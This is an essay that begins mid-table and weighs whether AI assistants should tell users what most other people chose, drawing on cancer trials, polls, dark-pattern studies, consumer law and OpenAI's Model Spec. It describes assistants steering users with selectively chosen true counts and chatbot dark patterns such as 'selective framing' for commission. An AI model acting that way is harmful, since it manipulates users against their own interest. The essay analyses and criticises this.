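| Report outcomes but not popularity | How often updates cause faults or stop attacks | Survival and side effects | Results in cities that built trams |
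| Keep it out of moral and political questions | 92% of users have them on | Share of similar men who choose monitoring | Arguments on each side |

### When a majority is relevant

The number of people who chose an option can be evidence that it is good, or part of what makes it good. A messaging app is useful only if the people a user wants to reach have it too, so its popularity would matter even if everyone had picked it at random. The total can be misleading, though, because the people who matter are the user's own contacts. If 700 of 1,000 users chose one app but 18 of this user's 20 friends have the other, the less popular app is more useful to this user.

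What most people chose is irrelevant to some questions. If a user asks whether to forgive a brother who lied, they learn nothing about this brother from other people's choices, and the fact that forgiving is common doesn't make it a better choice.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a test for the evidence case in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Suppose one person already believes a claim, and a second person agrees. The second person adds evidence only if this ratio is above 1:

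P(second agrees | first agrees, claim true) / P(second agrees | first agrees, claim false).

A guru's followers would agree with the guru whether a claim was true or false. The ratio of their agreement rate on true claims to their rate on false ones is therefore 1, so agreement from even a thousand of them is no evidence that a claim is true. Someone who agrees with 90% of the guru's true claims and 60% of the false ones has a ratio of 1.5, so that person's agreement is some evidence.

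Most of the 920 users are like the followers. If 800 of the 1,000 have never opened the settings page, nearly all of them would have automatic updates on whether or not updates were a good idea. Their inaction is still weak evidence in favour of updates, because a disastrous update would have sent many of them looking for the switch. Of the 200 who did open the page, 120, or 60%, left updates on. The 92% mostly reflects the manufacturer's choice, so an assistant reporting people's judgement would give the 60% figure instead.

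### The case for volunteering it

The best argument for volunteering a popularity figure is that it is relevant evidence, and adults can decide for themselves how much weight to give it. Canada's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Thomson Newspapers v. Canada* (1998), when it struck down a ban on publishing new polls in the last three days of a campaign. The majority thought the state should presume voters mature enough to judge polls for themselves. Other countries disagree, including Italy, which bans publishing polls in the fifteen days before a vote.

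Supporters can add that language models already tend to favour popular options even when they don't mention popularity, so staying silent about it isn't neutral. People may also be acting on a false belief about others, like the Saudi husbands who underestimated support for women working.

The charge of paternalism is weaker than it looks, though, because any answer leaves out thousands of relevant facts. Leaving one out is paternalistic only if the reason is that the user can't be trusted with it. An assistant that omits the 920 because they are poor evidence is doing ordinary editing, but it would be paternalistic to refuse the figure to a user who asks for it. The paternalism argument therefore supports answering direct questions honestly more strongly than it supports volunteering the figure.

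The comparison with polls is also imperfect because pollsters publish their methods and rival polls appear in the same week, while a user in a private chat has no such checks.

The cancer case shows how quickly the majority choice can change. Cooperberg and colleagues (2023) studied a registry of American urology practices and found that the share of men with low-risk prostate cancer who chose monitoring rose from 26.5% in 2014 to 59.6% in 2021. Among individual doctors, the share ranged from 0% to 100%. A truthful assistant would have told a man in 2014 that most patients like him did not choose monitoring, and a man in 2021 that most did. The cancer itself had not changed, and the figure mainly reflected what doctors recommended. Their recommendations are some evidence about the treatments, but a man could learn more by asking a second doctor.

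### Waiting until the user asks

Giving the figure only on request respects people who want to make up their own mind.

Some evidence suggests that many users are not in a frame of mind to weigh a figure they didn't ask for. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied how people bring personal questions to language models. It calls a request oracular if the user asks the model to supply the judgement or decision, as in "What should my fitness goals be?" A request for some approaches to setting fitness goals is not oracular, because the user keeps the decision.

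A language model sorted about 60,000 messages that people sent to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, and another 8,526 from 2026. When people wanted to understand someone or judge whether something was right, over 90% of requests in both sets were oracular, meaning that users left the judgment to the assistant. When people were choosing what to do, only 44% of requests in the older set and 45% in the newer one were oracular. In the rest, users asked for options or consequences, so a rule designed only for people who hand over their decisions would fit them badly.

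Cheng and colleagues also had 52 people run their own chat histories, 140,834 messages in all, through the same analysis. The odds that a person's subjective question was oracular rose by 40% a year, so someone whose subjective questions were oracular 50% of the time would reach 58% a year later. However, oracular requests stayed flat as a share of all messages. Participants underestimated how often they made these requests, and many were unhappy when they saw the results. They all used AI for personal matters and were willing to have their histories analysed, so they may not be typical. The study didn't measure whether anyone followed the answers.

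If a man asks an assistant whether to have an operation, also telling him how many other users chose it would probably reinforce the assistant's verdict if the majority agreed with it. The advice would then seem to come from two authorities, although the majority may have asked the same assistant. If the majority disagreed, the count could help him by giving him a reason to question the verdict.

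A count of what others chose might also help someone discover what they want. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin flip revealed the preference they already had. Similarly, a man who feels disappointed on hearing that most patients choose monitoring has learned something about his own preference. But a coin flip would help him equally well, without the risk of being mistaken for medical evidence.

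The main weakness of waiting for users to ask is that they can't ask about mistakes they don't know they've made. A father who wrongly assumes his colleagues would resent his parental leave, for example, has no reason to ask for a survey. An assistant could first ask whether he would like to know what people at similar firms think. He can decline, though the offer itself implies that the answer matters.

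### Outcomes instead of choices

People who ask what others did often want to know whether it went well. For prostate cancer, the British ProtecT trial provides a good answer. It randomly assigned 1,643 men with localized cancer to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy, and Hamdy and colleagues (2023) reported the results after 15 years.

| | Monitoring | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 3.1% | 2.2% |
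| Cancer had spread | 9.4% | 4.7% |

The difference in deaths could easily be due to chance, but the difference in spread is unlikely to be. In later years, roughly twice as many men in the surgery group as in the monitoring group needed pads for leaking urine. A man who fears incontinence and a man who fears the cancer spreading may reasonably use these results to make different choices. Once they had heard the results, neither would learn much more about the treatments from the 59.6% figure.

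Outcomes are also easy to get for automatic updates, because the manufacturer can count crashes and successful attacks among users with each setting. These counts are harder to interpret than the results of a trial, since people who turn updates off may be experts who look after their computers in other ways. For the tram line, outcomes in other cities provide evidence about passenger numbers and costs, but the cities that built trams were probably the ones where trams made most sense.

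A strict ban on popularity information would still keep some useful information from users. If a man's surgeon has mentioned only surgery, hearing that more than half of similar patients choose monitoring tells him that it is a normal option he can raise without seeming reckless, which trial results alone might not do. When a treatment is too new for its outcomes to be known, the choices of well-informed patients may be the best evidence available, though the assistant should not present them as results.

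### Moral and political questions

Part of the argument against telling users what most others believe about moral questions is that it doesn't help them understand why an act is right or wrong. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills argues that morality requires this understanding, and that people don't get it by taking someone's word. A user who becomes a vegetarian because 60% of other users think eating meat is wrong could not explain what is wrong with it, or work out whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too.

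David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that understanding isn't the only thing that matters. If someone else is more likely to be right, and a mistake would wrong other people, then a person who insists on their own judgement puts those people at greater risk for the sake of their own moral growth. This is a strong reply when the other person really is more reliable, but it gives little support to deferring to a majority of users, because nobody has a record of how often such majorities get moral questions right.

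Voting raises a separate problem, because a vote is itself a way of counting judgements. Suppose 48% of the people who decide for themselves support the tram, but an early poll wrongly shows it ahead. If a tenth of voters follow the poll and the rest vote as they otherwise would, the tram wins with 53.2%, so the poll's error has changed the result of a vote meant to measure residents' judgement. An assistant with a billion users might have this effect, though one newspaper's readers could hardly cause it.

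But voters sometimes need to know how popular each candidate is. If three candidates are polling at 42%, 40% and 18%, and the one with the most votes wins, a supporter of the third may want to vote for whichever of the two leaders they prefer. They need a poll to know who the leaders are. If a rule barred assistants from sharing any popularity information about politics, this voter would be told less than a newspaper reader. This reason doesn't apply to the tram referendum, which has only two answers.

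Correcting a mistaken belief about what others think can also be valuable in politics, since people who wrongly think they are alone in a view may keep quiet. The assistant can report a poll as a fact about public opinion while making clear that it doesn't settle whether a policy is good. It should use a proper poll, not a count of its own users.

### When a true statement becomes pressure

A true figure can mislead because of what listeners infer from hearing it. *Logic and Conversation* (1975), by the philosopher Paul Grice, explains that people assume a speaker's remarks are relevant, and so take them to mean more than the words state. If a man says he is inclined to wait and the assistant answers "most men in your position have surgery", he will take this as a recommendation. If he had asked whether it was unusual to choose surgery, he would take the same sentence only as an answer to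 his question.

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. Their definition suggests testing popularity information by asking whether a figure would still influence users who knew its source, the other figures the assistant could have quoted, and why the assistant chose this one. The 92% figure fails, because most users would discount it if they knew about the 800 people who never opened the settings page. The number of a user's friends who have a messaging app passes easily.

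The test misses some kinds of pressure. People can know why a majority makes them uncomfortable and still give in, as some participants did when five software agents urged them to donate. An assistant adds to that discomfort if it repeats the figure after the user has decided, or describes the minority as odd. But someone who wants to do what their friends do is still acting autonomously, because fitting in is one of their own preferences, to weigh against the others.

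Pressure matters most when the user can't easily resist it. A frightened patient may take "most people agree to this" as a sign that refusing would be difficult. Someone adjusting a program's settings can ignore the same sentence, or follow it and change the setting back later.

### Selling with a selected count

A provider that earns more from one option has a reason to mention how many people chose it only when the number favours that option, and it can do this without lying. Suppose a shopping assistant earns a higher commission on one of two equally popular phones. It could pick a week, region or group of customers in which that phone happened to sell better, and truthfully tell the user that "most students choose this one".

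Online shops already make heavy use of messages about what other customers did. For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur and colleagues (2019) used automated software to search about 53,000 product pages on 11,000 shopping websites for dark patterns, which are designs that steer users towards decisions they might not otherwise make. Of the 1,818 examples they found, 313 were messages about other customers' activity, such as how many people had just bought or viewed a product, and 12 were testimonials of uncertain origin. Some of the activity messages were false because the website's code generated fictitious customers or random numbers. The search covered only text, so it probably missed many examples.

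Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested several designs by offering Americans a costly data-protection service. Messages suggesting that many others had accepted the offer had a moderate effect. Hiding information and asking trick questions worked better, while urging people to act immediately did not increase acceptance.

True messages about popularity can mislead people just as invented ones can. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, investigated hotel booking sites that told customers how many others were looking at the same hotel. Those people might have been searching for different dates, and so not competing for the same room. In 2019 the sites agreed to make this clear.

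*Designed to Agree* (Slachmuijlder, 2026) describes a review by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, that identified 37 dark patterns relevant to chatbots. One is "selective framing", in which a chatbot shapes what users perceive by presenting information selectively. A count of other users' choices fits that description if it is selected to influence the user, even if the number is accurate. Researchers would also find such counts harder to detect in private chats than on the shopping websites that Mathur and colleagues searched.

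### Consumer law and the EU AI Act

American law bans deceptive commercial practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the decision, whether or not the seller intended to mislead. Sellers must also have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them. A shop would therefore be at legal risk if its AI assistant said "most customers choose this phone" only because the sentence was plausible, even if the claim turned out to be true. Since October 2024, a separate FTC rule has also banned fake reviews, including ones written by AI, and the sale or purchase of fake followers and views.

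European Union law comes closer to addressing selectively reported counts. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers presentation that is likely to deceive the average consumer and change what they buy, "even if the information is factually correct". It also covers leaving out important information. A bank that advertised plan A to a customer with "most savers choose it" might break the directive if it knew that most savers with that customer's needs chose plan B. Amendments that took effect in 2022 specifically ban fake reviews and misrepresented social endorsements.

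These laws protect people mainly as customers. They would apply to an assistant that sells phones, and probably to one that earns commission on savings plans. They have little to do with a referendum, and it is less clear how they apply to a provider that gives bad advice about a product it earns nothing from.

The EU AI Act isn't limited to sales, but its ban on manipulation has a high threshold. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these do all of the following:

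- appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision;
- lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to.

The Act also prohibits systems that cause such harm by exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025. An invented count that scared cancer patients away from an operation they needed could plausibly meet the threshold, but a true, one-sided count that cost a saver £86 almost certainly would not. The Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings extra duties. A general assistant that mentions a poll is not obviously such a system.

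Lying about what other people chose is already illegal in most sales. The law is much less clear about true figures that an assistant selects for one user in private, and a regulator would have to discover the practice before acting on it.

### What OpenAI's Model Spec requires

Providers also set their own rules. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The company revised it on 29 October 2026, and its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents five underlying values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's summary of the changes, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), mentions no rule about popularity information. OpenAI may well not have one, in which case a model would have to decide from more general principles.

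Objectivity is the most relevant of these. According to Newsroom America, users and developers can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it should not adopt one merely because they seem to want to hear it. A model that mentioned the 700 savers only to users who already leaned towards plan A would seem to break this rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that users rely on objectivity and truthfulness, so only explicit instructions can override them.

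Earlier versions of the Model Spec dealt more directly with steering. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reported that the model must not steer users by selectively emphasising or omitting key perspectives on topics such as climate policy and taxation. On that reading, an assistant could quote a poll about the tram line if it also gave the arguments on both sides, because a poll alone would emphasise one side without explaining it.

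The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* told the model to answer medical and financial questions with information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. In one example, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares. The approved answer mentions that broad index funds serve most people's financial goals better than individual shares do. This is not popularity information, because it concerns what suits most people, which can differ from what most people buy.

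The current version of the Model Spec also discusses paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and it can "surface these considerations and help the user reflect". Supporters of volunteering popularity information could cite this passage, since what others chose may be relevant information that the user has overlooked. Opponents could cite it too, because a user who learns what most people chose can just as easily follow them without reflecting.

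OpenAI's rules on commercial influence are clearer. In its March explanation, OpenAI cites commitments to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue, and never to intentionally use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. The second commitment covers only OpenAI's own products. A shop that builds an assistant on the same model writes its own instructions. Maginative reports that developers may not secretly push an agenda while claiming neutrality, but a customer cannot check whether a shop chose its popularity figures selectively.

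OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz complains instead that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. A question about popularity could be a difficult case. The man with prostate cancer, who has heard the trial results and is leaning towards surgery, might ask, "Is that what most people do?" The model would have to tell him that it isn't, without making him feel that he has chosen wrongly.
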